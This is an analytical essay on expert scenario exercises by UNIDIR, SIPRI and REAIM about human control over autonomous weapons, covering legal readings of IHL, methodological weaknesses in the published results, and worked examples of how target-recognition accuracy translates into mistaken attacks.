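Much therefore depends on how its designers programmed it. Persi Paoli and colleagues described how a military drone typically behaves when it loses contact with its ground station. It starts a countdown, and if the link does not return in time, it flies to a preset area and circles. After a further wait, it might return to base or crash in a place that people chose before the mission. A loitering munition could follow a similar rule and abandon its attack. That would address the lawyers' worry but remove the advantage that some of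 the officers wanted.

Somebody has to make this choice before launch. In the iceberg, planning for lost communications is in the tactical planning layer, just below the part that UNIDIR tested.

### From scores to a conclusion

Persi Paoli and colleagues collected the scores to start discussion on concrete results, not to provide statistically significant data. They reported no consensus, and no scenario was a clear case for permitting all autonomy or prohibiting all of it across the five steps. They also designed the scenarios to discourage people from applying observations to other contexts.

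Their first conclusion nevertheless has no such limits. Introducing it with the words "we might conclude", they said that a weapon carrying out all five steps without human control or supervision is beyond current technology, undesirable for armed forces and unlawful. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a companion paper from the same year, repeated the point but added "still, in all likelihood", which is closer to the evidence.

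Participants chose the option they thought most suitable, so a lawyer who chose "in the loop" did not necessarily consider "off the loop" unlawful. Few participants chose direct control across all the steps, just as few chose off the loop, but nobody would infer that keeping a weapon under direct control throughout is infeasible or illegal. To find out what the law forbids, UNIDIR would have needed to ask its legal experts which options they considered unlawful.

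The legal part of the conclusion is also problematic because Persi Paoli and colleagues left open whether only people may make the evaluations that IHL requires, or artificial agents could too. If machines might be allowed to make them, full autonomy is not unlawful in principle. It could still have been unlawful with the technology of 2021 because no machine made such evaluations well enough, but that conclusion needs checking again whenever the technology improves.

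It is also unclear which weapons the conclusion covers. If limits that people set before launch count as human control, the conclusion covers almost no weapons, since even the Harpy attacks only the types of radar in the library people gave it. If only human involvement during the five steps counts, the Harpy comes very close to fitting the description, yet it is in service, so at least one military must have found it both feasible and desirable.

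The discussions give some support to the conclusion. Technical experts described AI that failed on slightly unexpected inputs, and officers saw no incentive to use a weapon whose behaviour they could not predict or limit. These are good reasons to doubt that a fully autonomous weapon would have worked well in a complicated setting in 2021. They are less persuasive for a weapon with one narrow task in an empty area, and the experts disagreed about that case.

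The second conclusion is that autonomy in selected tasks might be acceptable, depending on the context and on proper legal and operational safeguards. The exercises support this conclusion much better than the first, but it adds little to what the CCW's parties had agreed in 2019. The new information is in the step-by-step results, which show where experts were more willing to accept autonomy and where lawyers and officers differed.

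### An average that nobody chose

Persi Paoli and colleagues used the phrase "on average" for every step except assess. Averages can mislead on this kind of scale. For example, the levels could be numbered 1 (direct control), 2 (in the loop), 3 (on the loop) and 4 (off the loop). If five of ten experts chose direct control for the engage step and the other five chose on the loop, the average would be 2, a level nobody chose.

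The median is often used when an average is misleading, but here it is also 2. A second panel in which all ten experts chose "in the loop" would have the same average and median. A rule that required human approval for every strike would suit everyone on that second panel, but half of the first panel would think it too weak and the other half unnecessarily strict. The rule might still be a workable compromise, but the first panel didn't propose it.

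The numbers are also arbitrary. The difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is arguably larger than the others, because a weapon can strike without approval once the human is only "on the loop". An organiser who numbered the levels 1, 2, 4 and 5 to reflect this would get an average of 2.5 from the same ten votes, which matches none of the levels.

The average score also depends on who is invited. If the five votes for "direct control" came from lawyers and the five for "on the loop" came from officers, a panel of two lawyers and eight officers with the same views would average 2.6, which rounds to "on the loop".

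Something similar can happen within one person's answers. An expert might choose off the loop for finding and for fixing and tracking, then direct control for the other three steps. The average would be 2.2, close to "in the loop", even though all five choices were extremes. Persi Paoli and colleagues reported that most experts converged towards options that kept people involved, and that few chose either extreme "across the steps". This expert would fit that description without picking a single middle option.

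Nothing suggests that the responses behind UNIDIR's averages were split as neatly as these, but readers can't rule that out without the counts. Five steps, four levels and four scenarios make 80 counts for each profession. All 240 would fit on a page or two, and UNIDIR could have printed them with the same warning against statistical analysis.

### Who took part

Persi Paoli and colleagues listed the countries with at least one expert in the exercises. The list has 71 names, four fewer than the stated 75:

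| Region | Countries listed |
|---|---|
| Africa and the Middle East | 15 |
| Asia–Pacific | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 10 |
| Latin America | 18 |
| Western Europe and North America | 18 |

UNIDIR's annual report for 2021 gives yet another set of figures: five exercises, 200 experts and more than 80 countries. The differences hardly affect the findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact totals.

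The absence of China, Israel, Türkiye and Pakistan from the list, which includes Russia, Ukraine, the United States, India and South Korea, is more important. Israel developed the Harpy, China and Türkiye are major producers of military drones, and Pakistan has actively argued for strict limits. Many other countries, including Egypt, Iran and South Africa, are also missing, so these four do not account for the whole shortfall.

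The 198 experts came from 75 countries, fewer than three per country on average, so at least 14 countries cannot have had an expert from each of the three professions. A difference between lawyers' and officers' views might therefore partly reflect which countries sent lawyers and which sent officers. The exercises gathered views from an unusually wide range of countries, but they can't show any single country's views.

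### What has changed since 2021

When participants considered the future, UNIDIR told them to look five to ten years ahead and assume gradual progress from the technology of the time. Five years have now passed, and several of the assumptions now look wrong.

Persi Paoli and colleagues compared autonomous weapons with autonomous vehicles, and noted that fully autonomous cars were then still being tested and not available to the public. In October 2026, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a fully autonomous ride. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported that the company gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September.

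Robotaxis show that the general forecast was too cautious, but they are only modest evidence about weapons. As Persi Paoli and colleagues pointed out, people adapt roads to help autonomous cars, while an enemy tries to confuse an autonomous weapon with jamming, false signals and camouflage. Success on roads therefore doesn't show that a munition can identify a camouflaged truck.

Technical experts in 2021 also described AI as limited to specific tasks, and regarded a single system that could transfer its learning between tasks as an aspiration. General-purpose models that work with text, images and computer code have since become ordinary products. The experts' concern about brittleness still applies in combat, where deliberate deception might cause such models to fail.

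The legal experts' assumption of constant communication has proved the least realistic. In Ukraine, jamming regularly cuts the link between drones and their operators, so developers have given the drones more autonomy. In June, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported that operators still flew the drones by hand towards the target, but that neural networks could recognise objects and steer the final approach. In August, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, described drones that can finish a strike after jamming has cut off the operator (24 Канал, *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). By October, use of AI-guided drones in the war was growing and jamming might be losing its effect, according to Maksym Savanevskyi in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026).

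These are press accounts, partly from one side in the war, and they give no figures for how often such drones hit the wrong target. The drones also aren't fully autonomous if a person has already picked the target. But on UNIDIR's grid, their division of control is almost the opposite of what the experts preferred. In 2021, the experts were most willing to accept autonomy in finding and tracking targets, and wanted the strictest human control over the engagement. With these drones, a person finds and chooses the target, and the machine takes over for the last stretch. If jamming has cut the link by then, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

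The military part of UNIDIR's conclusion has held up better than the technical part. Valle's article describes full autonomy as possibly feasible but hardly desirable for the military. That may change, since McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, saw the war pushing both sides' technology toward full autonomy. Better technology removes some of the legal objections, but others remain, including whether a machine may make the required judgements at all.

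UNIDIR's newer scenarios no longer assume that the link will hold. In the 2026 Compendium, Persi Paoli and colleagues included electronic interference as a variable in the assault-in-fog scenario, so a group can consider whether it would still want to use the weapon after losing the link.

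## Changing the weapon, the target and the setting to find limits

UNIDIR's Compendium does not specify the weapon. SIPRI wrote full specifications for two imaginary loitering munitions for an exercise in Stockholm on 22–23 January 2024. It then changed what each one attacked, where it flew and how it recognised its targets, to see where experts would draw the lines in a two-tier approach.

Bruun, who wrote up the results, thanks 22 experts, while SIPRI's notice of the event gives 25 participants. The participants, most of them IHL lawyers, included military lawyers and policy advisers from governments on six continents, and people from universities, civil society and the ICRC. They spoke under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Bruun reports opinion in phrases such as "most" and "about half", without counts, though in a group of this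 size "about half" means eleven or twelve people.

### A weapon review, then a mission

Each scenario had two phases. In the first, participants acted as if they were reviewing a new weapon. Their review was broader than the legal review that Article 36 requires, because they could object on any ground. On a form, they marked the weapon as entirely permissible, permissible with limits, or off-limits, or said they needed to know more. Anyone who wanted limits or a ban also marked whether the reasons were legal, ethical, operational, political or something else.

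In the second phase, participants read about a mission and chose the control measures it would need. The form listed three kinds:

- Control over the system: limits on the types of target, on the area and time of operation and on the weapon's effects, plus fail-safe mechanisms.
- Control over the environment: keeping civilians away with exclusion zones, barriers or warnings, and staying informed about what is happening in the area.
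- Control through human–machine interaction: supervising the weapon, being able to intervene and deactivate it, and training its users.

SIPRI and the ICRC had developed this grouping from a workshop in June 2019, which also used invented cases on land, at sea and in the air. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that no single mix of measures suits every case, but that most foreseeable cases need all three kinds. Their central idea is that control measures must compensate for the user's uncertainty about the strike, and that where one kind is weak the others must be stronger. For example, a crew defending a ship against many missiles can't judge each one in time, so it needs tighter limits on the system and the surroundings.

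In the 2020 report, Boulanin and colleagues also thought that a weapon aimed at people would probably need human supervision or approval in all circumstances, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. They thought a weapon aimed at equipment might not need supervision in some narrow circumstances. SIPRI's 2024 exercise tested both judgements by setting its two munitions mainly in communication-denied environments, so participants had to decide whether the other kinds of control were enough without supervision.

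### Alpha-100 and Beta-100

Alpha-100 is an anti-armour munition that can search 20 square kilometres for up to two hours. It carries at most 20 kilograms, and its armour-piercing warhead has a blast of about three metres. Infrared cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, record an object's shape, heat and height. The software then applies fixed rules to decide whether the object is a tank or another armoured vehicle. In the scenario's imaginary tests, Alpha-100 recognised targets with 85% accuracy on open ground in dry daylight and 65% in cluttered surroundings. SIPRI reported the same weakness in real systems in 2017. Alpha-100 has not been trained to recognise objects it must not attack, and it can't recognise people.

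Beta-100 attacks people who are visibly armed and in uniform. It can search 15 square kilometres for up to 20 minutes and carries at most 1.5 kilograms. It uses deep learning, and its training data included saws, shovels and video cameras so that it could distinguish them from weapons. It holds its fire if it detects a person with arms raised above the head. It can recognise medical, UN and press emblems with 88% accuracy. SIPRI gave it no way to recognise wounded soldiers who can't raise their arms.

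Each munition had two variations. The details below come from the annex to Bruun's report, which differs in places from the main text and diagrams.

| Version | Target | Setting | How it recognises targets | Accuracy in good conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-100 | Tanks and other armoured vehicles | Unpopulated combat zone | Fixed rules | 85% |
| Alpha, variation 1 | The same | Countryside between two villages | Machine learning | 95% |
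| Alpha, variation 2 | Also pick-up trucks with a mounted turret | A highway civilians normally use | Machine learning | 88% |
| Beta-100 | Armed people in uniform | Trenches in unpopulated mountains, where medics or journalists may be present | Deep learning | 85% |
| Beta, variation 1 | Particular high-ranking officers | Cities | Facial recognition | Not given |
| Beta, variation 2 | Civilians taking part in hostilities | Places unsafe for troops | Weapon detection, posture and emotion recognition | Not given |

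In its first variation, Alpha also deactivates itself if it detects a civilian object within 20 metres of a target. That safeguard relies on the same software as the attack, so a lorry the software mistakes for a tank would not trigger it.

State A owns both munitions and is defending itself against State B, which has seized territory along their border. IHL applies equally to both sides, so State A's role as defender should not affect any legal answer, but it may have made participants more tolerant of the weapons. UNIDIR later avoided this problem by not saying how its imaginary war began.

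### Tanks, trucks and trenches

Most participants accepted the use of Alpha-100 against tanks in the empty combat zone, even for two hours without a link. A tank is a military objective by nature, so the weapon's user can presume at launch that it will still be a lawful target when the munition finds it. Some participants wanted to allow attacks only on large, stationary and valuable military objects, which would exclude a moving tank. A few objected to attacking any tank with a crew inside, because they considered it dehumanising for an autonomous weapon to harm people even indirectly. The group was most comfortable with this case, which was also the closest to existing practice. According to Sari (2026), armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places mostly free of civilians.

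A pick-up truck is a civilian object that becomes a military objective only through its use, and it can stop being one after the weapon is launched if its owner removes the mounted gun. All the participants wanted much stricter controls, and more than half said that nobody should design or use an autonomous weapon to attack objects whose status depends on their use, location or purpose. Some also doubted that software could tell a mounted turret from a civilian load of similar shape. Those who did not want a full ban thought it would depend on where the truck was, how much its destruction mattered and what weapon the commander would use instead. Some of them would still have ruled out such attacks wherever civilians were present.

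Participants were evenly divided over using Beta-100 against soldiers in trenches. Opponents argued that the risk of killing people who were wounded or surrendering was too high even with no civilians nearby, and that no programmer could turn the signs of surrender into reliable data. Supporters replied that the law requires the user, not the munition, to judge who is hors de combat, and that existing practice allows some time between that judgement and the strike. They would have imposed very strict limits on area and duration.

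Part of this dispute is about when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues argued in 2020 that it begins at activation, because everyone in the area who fits the target profile is in danger from then on. IHL requires an attacker to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected. With no link to Beta-100, its user would never learn that a soldier had surrendered, and could not cancel the attack anyway. The two halves of the group in effect disagreed about whether a commander may legally choose a weapon that makes cancelling impossible.

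All participants rejected the version of Beta that would attack civilians taking part in hostilities. This version would use the presence of a weapon, an "offensive posture" and signs of emotion to infer that a person intended to use force. Most participants pointed out that even people struggle to make this judgement in real time. A few said they might reconsider if Beta responded instead to an action, such as a person firing a gun. Almost everyone still held that armed forces should never use autonomous weapons against civilians taking part in hostilities.

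### Civilians, machine learning and tracing responsibility

Every participant wanted stricter controls where civilians might be present, but they disagreed about banning the weapon there outright. Those who favoured a ban argued that a user can't judge proportionality in advance if people keep moving through the area. Some conceded that a lawful use might exist in theory, but thought the general risk outweighed it. Others would have limited the weapon to shorter flights and smaller areas, or to very valuable targets, since the proportionality rule allows more incidental harm when the military advantage is greater.

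Many participants would have allowed an autonomous weapon in populated areas only if a person supervised it in real time and could intervene. Bruun comments that such a weapon would no longer count as autonomous. That comment seems to conflict with SIPRI's own definition, which includes weapons that a person watches and can override.

About half of the group considered machine learning in target recognition off-limits in itself, even though it raised Alpha's accuracy from 85% to 95%. They worried that users could not understand the software well enough to anticipate what it would do. The other half thought limits on time and area could compensate. Participants agreed far more about weapons that keep learning after activation, because such a weapon could change its own targeting criteria without the user's knowledge. Bruun writes at one point that most participants considered this impermissible,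 and at another that everyone seemed to. This was the closest the group came to agreeing to prohibit a technical feature.

Participants also split roughly in half over whether investigators must be able to explain a weapon's computations after an unlawful strike. Half wanted to prohibit Alpha's machine-learning version because they thought no one could trace a violation back through its software. The others replied that the law doesn't require explainable software, and that clear records of who was responsible for what would be enough to find the people at fault. Everyone seemed to agree that using a weapon without any way to trace earlier decisions, such as those in programming and testing, would be highly problematic.

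The answers on supervision are the hardest to reconcile. Many participants said that control requires the ability to cancel an attack until the last minute, yet most tolerated Alpha-100, which nobody could call off once the link was lost. The two positions may have come from different people, or some people may have made an exception for tanks in empty terrain. A tally of the completed forms could have settled this, but Bruun did not publish one.

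### More than one unpredictable variable

Bruun found that most participants considered a case problematic, and sometimes impermissible, once more than one of its three main variables was unpredictable, though few of them stated this as a rule. The target is unpredictable if it is something other than a military objective by nature, the environment if civilians may be present, and the system if it uses machine learning to recognise targets. One source of uncertainty seemed manageable if the other two variables were predictable enough to compensate.

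This is the compensation idea of 2020 in a form that negotiators could use, but the exercise was not well designed to test it, because none of the six versions has exactly one unpredictable variable by Bruun's criteria. Alpha-100 in the empty combat zone has none. Its first variation has two, because SIPRI added machine learning and the villages at the same time, and its second has all three. Every version of Beta has at least two, since all of them use machine learning and attack people.

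SIPRI therefore never gave the group complete scenarios that compared one unpredictable variable with two, although participants may have considered the difference in discussion. It could have added two cases, one with the machine-learning version of Alpha against tanks in the empty zone and the other with the original Alpha-100 against tanks between the villages. If most participants had accepted both but rejected the combination, the evidence for the pattern would be much stronger.

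Simple arithmetic is another reason to expect such a pattern. The expected number of mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles is the number of those vehicles present multiplied by the chance that the software misjudges each one. If either is close to zero, the expected number of attacks is small even if the other is high.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Many participants thought that 85% accuracy was too low in any context. Others wanted to know about the target, the surroundings, the alternatives and how the weapon fails, since a weapon that flies into the ground when it malfunctions is much less worrying than one that attacks something else.

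The following example is the author's own illustration, and its vehicle counts do not come from SIPRI. An area contains 10 tanks and 40 civilian vehicles of similar size and shape. The software classifies each vehicle once, it is equally accurate with both kinds, and a munition attacks everything that it classifies as a tank. If the accuracy is *a*, written as a fraction, the share of attacks that hit civilian vehicles is:

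40(1 − *a*) ÷ [10*a* + 40(1 − *a*)]

| Accuracy | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 6.5 | 14 | 68% |
| 85% | 8.5 | 6 | 41% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |

When civilian vehicles outnumber tanks by four to one, a weapon with 85% accuracy makes 41% of its attacks in error, not 15%, because the software has many more chances to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. At 65%, the accuracy SIPRI gave Alpha-100 in clutter, most of the attacks are errors.

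Now suppose State A closes the road and only four civilian vehicles remain. The weapon with 85% accuracy would then make fewer than 7% of its attacks in error. In this example, controlling the environment reduces mistakes more than raising the accuracy to 95% does. If there were no civilian vehicles, as in a desert containing only tanks, the share of mistaken attacks would be zero at any accuracy. This casts some doubt on the group's shared view that a weapon with 50% accuracy or less would probably be indiscriminate in all circumstances, though using such a weapon in that desert would be wasteful.

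A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the software makes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines two measures that engineers often use instead. Precision is the share of the software's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the real targets that it finds. If the software classifies 43 of the 50 vehicles correctly, its accuracy is 86%. Its seven mistakes might all be missed tanks, so that it attacks three of the ten tanks and no civilian vehicles (100% precision, 30% recall). Or they might all be civilian vehicles, so that it attacks all ten tanks and seven civilian vehicles (59% precision, 100% recall). A lawyer would judge these two weapons very differently, and SIPRI's specification doesn't show which one Alpha-100 resembles.

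False positives are especially dangerous in autonomous weapons. A false identification can lead immediately to a lethal strike, whereas software that only advises people does harm if someone acts on its mistake (SIPRI, 2025).

The risk of misidentifying a vehicle grows with flight time. If the software checks every vehicle three times, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it mistakes a given civilian vehicle for a tank at least once rises from 15% with one check to about 39%. Real mistakes would not be independent, since a lorry that looks like a tank once will probably look like one again. Even so, a munition that circles for two hours has more opportunities to make this mistake than one that circles for ten minutes, which is a good reason to limit its flight time.

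None of this shows what error rate the law would accept. The damage per mistake also matters, as does the record of the artillery or aircraft the commander would otherwise use. A rule that set a minimum accuracy of, say, 90% could permit a weapon on a busy road but forbid a less accurate one in an empty valley, where its use would be safer.

### Two readings of the law

Bruun traces much of the disagreement to two ways of reading IHL. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac had already set these out in detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021), after a year of research and a series of online discussions with experts.

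On the results-based reading, the law exists to prevent unlawful harm, and commanders may use any combination of people and machines that prevents it. Human involvement is a remedy for the limits of technology, and less of it will be necessary as the technology improves. People under fire make mistakes because they are tired and frightened. If an autonomous munition with a small warhead would kill fewer civilians than an airstrike, a ban would push commanders towards the deadlier option. It would also be hard to reconcile with the duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing a weapon. The United States has argued that excluding autonomous weapons from populated areas could be counterproductive for this reason. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) takes a similar view, arguing that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction and define the weapons too broadly.

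The principle-based reading starts from the kind of judgement the law requires. To decide whether civilian harm would be excessive, someone has to weigh lives against a military advantage, and the two have no common unit. The value of destroying a bridge can also change within an hour. Better sensors would supply more facts for this judgement but could not make it, and IHL places the duty to take precautions on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. On this reading, even a munition that never made a mistake would leave its user with a judgement to make, which explains why raising accuracy from 85% to 95% could not change the minds of half the group.

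Supporters of the results-based reading need to know in advance how a weapon will perform, but the accuracy figures for SIPRI's munitions came from computer simulations and mock operations, mostly under good conditions. Supporters of the principle-based reading need to explain how close to the strike the human judgement must come. A user who studies an empty valley, selects tanks as the target and launches a munition on a ten-minute flight has exercised judgement too. Without some limit on the delay, their reading doesn't rule out even a very long flight.

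In practice the two camps are closer than this suggests. Both expect the user to foresee whether a weapon would have unlawful effects, and in 2020 Boulanin and colleagues found that both accepted the three kinds of control measure as a minimum. The disagreement will become more serious if the weapons get better, because only one side would then relax the controls. Bruun cautions that participants in both camps were probably influenced in their legal analysis by what they wanted for political, ethical or operational reasons. If so, settling the legal argument might change fewer minds than the lawyers hope.

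### Ethical objections without the reasoning

Several participants said Beta-100 might be lawful but they would not use it. They mentioned human dignity, or said the weapon reduces a person to data points, but mostly did not elaborate. Participants who raised ethics, human rights or the spread of weapons were more likely to want absolute bans, so these brief remarks had a large effect on the results.

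The 2020 report by Boulanin and colleagues explains two fuller arguments. The first is that when nobody decides to kill a particular person, nobody has recognised that person as a human being, and this damages the dignity of the user as well as the target. The second is that a soldier can show mercy to an enemy whom the law would allow him to kill, while an unsupervised weapon fires whenever the sensor data match the profile. Programming the weapon to respect a white flag would not restore the freedom to show mercy. Applied strictly, these arguments would rule out nearly every autonomous weapon, except perhaps those that attack uninhabited military objects such as incoming missiles.

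Bruun suggests that the exercise itself partly caused the thin discussion, since SIPRI wrote the scenarios mainly to provoke debate about IHL and invited mostly IHL lawyers. The method probably contributed too. Changing the weather, the accuracy or the distance to the nearest village reveals a lot about how someone weighs risks, but it never requires someone who objects in every case to explain why.

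The missing explanations matter because dignity could support several rules. If people object to encoding humans as targets, their objection covers Beta-100 but perhaps not an attack on a crewed tank. If they object to any death that nobody specifically chose, the objection also covers the tank, but they would need to explain why shelling a trench without seeing the people inside is different. A negotiator who hears only that a weapon is "dehumanising" can't tell which rule would satisfy the objector. SIPRI could have learned more by inviting a few ethicists and asking everyone who ticked "ethical considerations" what change to the weapon, if any, would remove their objection.

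### Why requirements were easier to agree on

Participants found it much easier to say what the users of an autonomous weapon should know and do than to name weapons that nobody should have. They largely agreed on three requirements. Users should understand the weapon, including what triggers a strike and how often it fails in different surroundings. This requires realistic testing and proper training. Users should know the area well, including how civilians move beyond the immediate target zone. Armed forces should make clear who is responsible for what, from the people who label the training data to the commander who orders the launch.

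Both readings of the law, the one focused on results and the one focused on human judgement, support these requirements, because users need to know enough to predict the results and to make the judgement. In 2021, Boulanin and colleagues had derived similar conditions from existing law: people must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, manage its operation so that those effects stay lawful, and trace what happened back to the individuals involved.

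A prohibition is harder to defend because it has to hold in every context. An opponent can defeat a ban on machine learning by finding one acceptable use, such as a short flight over an empty sea against a warship. Many participants thought that few technical features, if any, are unlawful in themselves. The group could support a general ban on weapons whose effects nobody can reasonably anticipate, control and trace, but disagreed again about which weapons it would cover.

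Bruun proposes restricting dangerous combinations instead, and existing treaties offer a model. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons forbids using air-delivered ones against a military objective within a concentration of civilians, but does not ban incendiary weapons outright. A similar rule for autonomous weapons might forbid attacks on objects that are military objectives only because of how they are used, wherever civilians may be present. That would satisfy some of the participants who opposed a total ban on such attacks, but not those who wanted one.

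The requirements were also easy to accept because they do not specify the most difficult quantities. Everyone could agree that the user of Alpha's machine-learning version should have extensive knowledge of how people travel between the two villages. The group did not say how many hours of drone footage that would take, or how old the footage could be at launch. Even if the user had all of this knowledge, the original disagreement would remain, with some participants allowing the launch and others forbidding it.

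## Running exercises region by region

Regional exercises are meant to bring out local knowledge, such as how people travel between two villages and what they carry. In some regions, herders carry guns to protect their livestock, an example that came up in UNIDIR's regional consultations on IHL in 2024 and 2025. The version of SIPRI's Beta munition that looked for a weapon and a threatening posture might have mistaken such a herder for a fighter.

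Threats also differ by region. Participants in the same consultations discussed autonomous weapons in connection with piracy, insurgency and organised crime. Afina reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that some Latin American and Caribbean participants in a later series saw no conflict between states in their region, and described armed forces that mainly do other work, such as building airports. SIPRI's 2024 scenarios and UNIDIR's first series, in 2020 and 2021, were all set in a war between two states, so they are a poor test of the rules that countries like these need.

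Governments also reach their legal positions in different ways. UNIDIR found that some start from their own laws and doctrine and bring these to regional and international talks, while others take a regional or international position and adapt it at home. An official whose country is waiting for a regional position may have little to say about a scenario, and an organiser could easily mistake this for a lack of interest.

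Regional meetings are hard to compare. Each has its own host, date and guest list, and sometimes its own version of the scenario, so any of these could explain a difference between two regions. Organisers usually promise not to reveal who said what. This helps officials speak frankly, but readers can't tell whether a view reported as regional came from many governments or from one that spoke often.

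### Four meetings on the law of armed conflict

UNIDIR's IHL consultations took place in The Hague (26–27 November 2024), Brasília (11–12 December), Pretoria (4–5 February 2025) and Singapore (11–13 February). The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Brazil and South Africa hosted the first three. Singapore's defence ministry hosted the last, in partnership with the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS). Government experts in law, policy and defence attended in person, with a few scholars, under the Chatham House Rule. UNIDIR held no separate meeting for Eastern Europe, although it also consulted selected representatives one to one.

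Each meeting included a scenario exercise, in which participants worked out what the law required and which practical measures would help people comply. They also discussed the rules that apply before, during and after an attack, and what kind of document could set out an interpretation of them. The models they considered included the Montreux Document on private military companies and the Tallinn Manual on cyber warfare. UNIDIR published neither the scenario nor attendance figures, and it did not say which ideas came from the scenario and which came from general discussion.

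| Phase | What it covers | Measures that participants discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Design, testing, purchase and legal review | Define the weapon's purpose; write IHL requirements into tenders, contracts and test metrics; use training data from the region where the weapon will operate; record the assumptions behind each legal review |
| During an attack | Planning an operation, then launch, search and strike | Study civilian movements and the risk of jamming; consider other weapons, tactics and times; limit the weapon in time and space; keep monitoring it and its surroundings; keep a means of suspending the attack |
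| After an attack | Assessment, investigation and possible withdrawal of the weapon | Assess every operation; keep records of authorisations and of the information fed into the weapon; suspend a suspect weapon during an investigation; review it again if its performance has changed |

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Many participants thought this definition covers an autonomous weapon's activation, launch, flight and search as well as its strike, which is consistent with the view Boulanin and colleagues took in 2020.

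Local knowledge matters for proportionality as well. Destroying a bridge does much more harm to civilians if they have no other way across. Participants wanted planners to gather this kind of information, and many thought a human commander should make the final judgement even when machines collect and process the data.

Article 58 of Additional Protocol I drew almost no discussion at any of the four meetings. It requires a party to protect civilians under its own control from the effects of enemy attacks, for instance by keeping its military objectives away from densely populated areas. UNIDIR treats the lack of discussion as a gap in the wider debate. The exercises may contribute to this gap because they usually cast participants as the side using the weapon. Many of the participating states are perhaps more likely to face an autonomous weapon than to launch one, and a scenario played from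 the defender's side would have made them consider where to place their own radars.

### Easier to agree on measures than on the law

Participants were generally more comfortable discussing how to comply with IHL than how to interpret it. SIPRI had a similar experience with its requirements and prohibitions. UNIDIR's design probably contributed, since officials asked for practical measures tend to supply them. But both supporters of a new treaty and people who thought existing law was enough were interested in such measures, though the treaty's supporters added that the work must not prejudice their aim.

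Agreement was weaker on measures that would cost money. Participants in every region accepted that legal reviews of new weapons matter, but governments disagreed about whether building the capacity to conduct them should be a priority. Only a handful of states have the staff and procedures for these reviews, and many others said they lacked funds, technical knowledge or people.

UNIDIR found three positions on the law. Some participants considered autonomous weapons unlawful by nature, and often also objected on ethical grounds to letting machines use lethal force. Others thought legality depends so heavily on context that nobody can condemn the whole category in advance. A group in between favoured a treaty that would reaffirm existing prohibitions, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons, but accepted that some autonomous weapons might help forces comply with the law.

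Participants also disagreed about accountability. Some feared that nobody would be answerable if a weapon acted without any human oversight, and saw a treaty as the remedy. Others replied that responsibility rests on the decision to deploy the weapon with knowledge of its characteristics and risks. Several older disputes also resurfaced, including one over when a civilian counts as taking a direct part in hostilities.

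UNIDIR observed that agencies of the same state sometimes wanted different outcomes, so a country's answer could depend on which ministry sent the delegate. UNIDIR also reported the results of the regional meetings together. Some participants considered the weapons unlawful by nature, but readers cannot tell whether this view was more common in Brasília than in The Hague. The consultations are therefore much better evidence of which disagreements exist worldwide than of how regions differ.

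UNIDIR reports that participants in all four places valued the scenario exercises, and that diplomats particularly appreciated hearing from military officers. This is plausible, but UNIDIR ran the exercises itself and later built the Compendium, so a simple feedback survey would have made the claim more convincing.

### Buying three systems in two months

The other series belongs to REAIM, the summits on responsible military AI. Its organisers held a first round of regional consultations in 2024, which UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* summarises. That round led to a recommendation to add a tabletop exercise, and UNIDIR ran one at each of the five consultations in 2025. Participants came from state delegations, industry, universities, civil society and international organisations.

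Participants played officials of a state in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three systems:

- electronic warfare equipment that uses AI to disrupt the enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals;
- a swarm of stealthy uncrewed vehicles that navigate autonomously and track the enemy's smuggling of goods;
- an AI decision-support system, added to existing battle-management software, that advises commanders on matters including the use of force.

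The swarm watches and tracks, and the decision-support system advises a person. Not all of these systems are weapons, and none is an autonomous weapon as UN drafts describe one.

UNIDIR offered ten measures that a buyer might demand. Participants discussed them in groups, then each voted for three per system. The votes are evidence about what buyers want from suppliers and reviewers. They relate to human control only indirectly, because none of the measures concerns whether a person must approve or supervise anything, but a commander who knows how a system was trained and tested can better anticipate what it will do.

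Some of the measures are hard to combine, and UNIDIR chose them partly for that reason. A state that takes over all maintenance of a system, for example, cannot easily hold the supplier responsible for its reliability throughout its life, because a supplier can hardly guarantee equipment that someone else repairs and retrains.

The table shows the percentage of each region's votes for eight of the ten measures. Each cell gives the figures for electronic warfare, the swarm and decision support, in that order.

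| Measure | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 13.3 / 9.8 / 17.1 | 14.7 / 6.5 / 17.9 | 23.3 / 15.6 / 16.1 | 12.5 / 25 / 18.5 | 3 / 10.6 / 17.6 |
| Regular performance reviews | 12.6 / 16.7 / 10.9 | 18.9 / 18.5 / 12.6 | 13.3 / 15.6 / 16.1 | 20.8 / 16.7 / 14.8 | 15.2 / 16.7 / 8.8 |
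| Independent third-party review | 2.2 / 4.5 / 2.3 | 0 / 0 / 1.1 | 13.3 / 3.1 / 16.1 | 8.3 / 0 / 11.1 | 1.5 / 0 / 4.4 |
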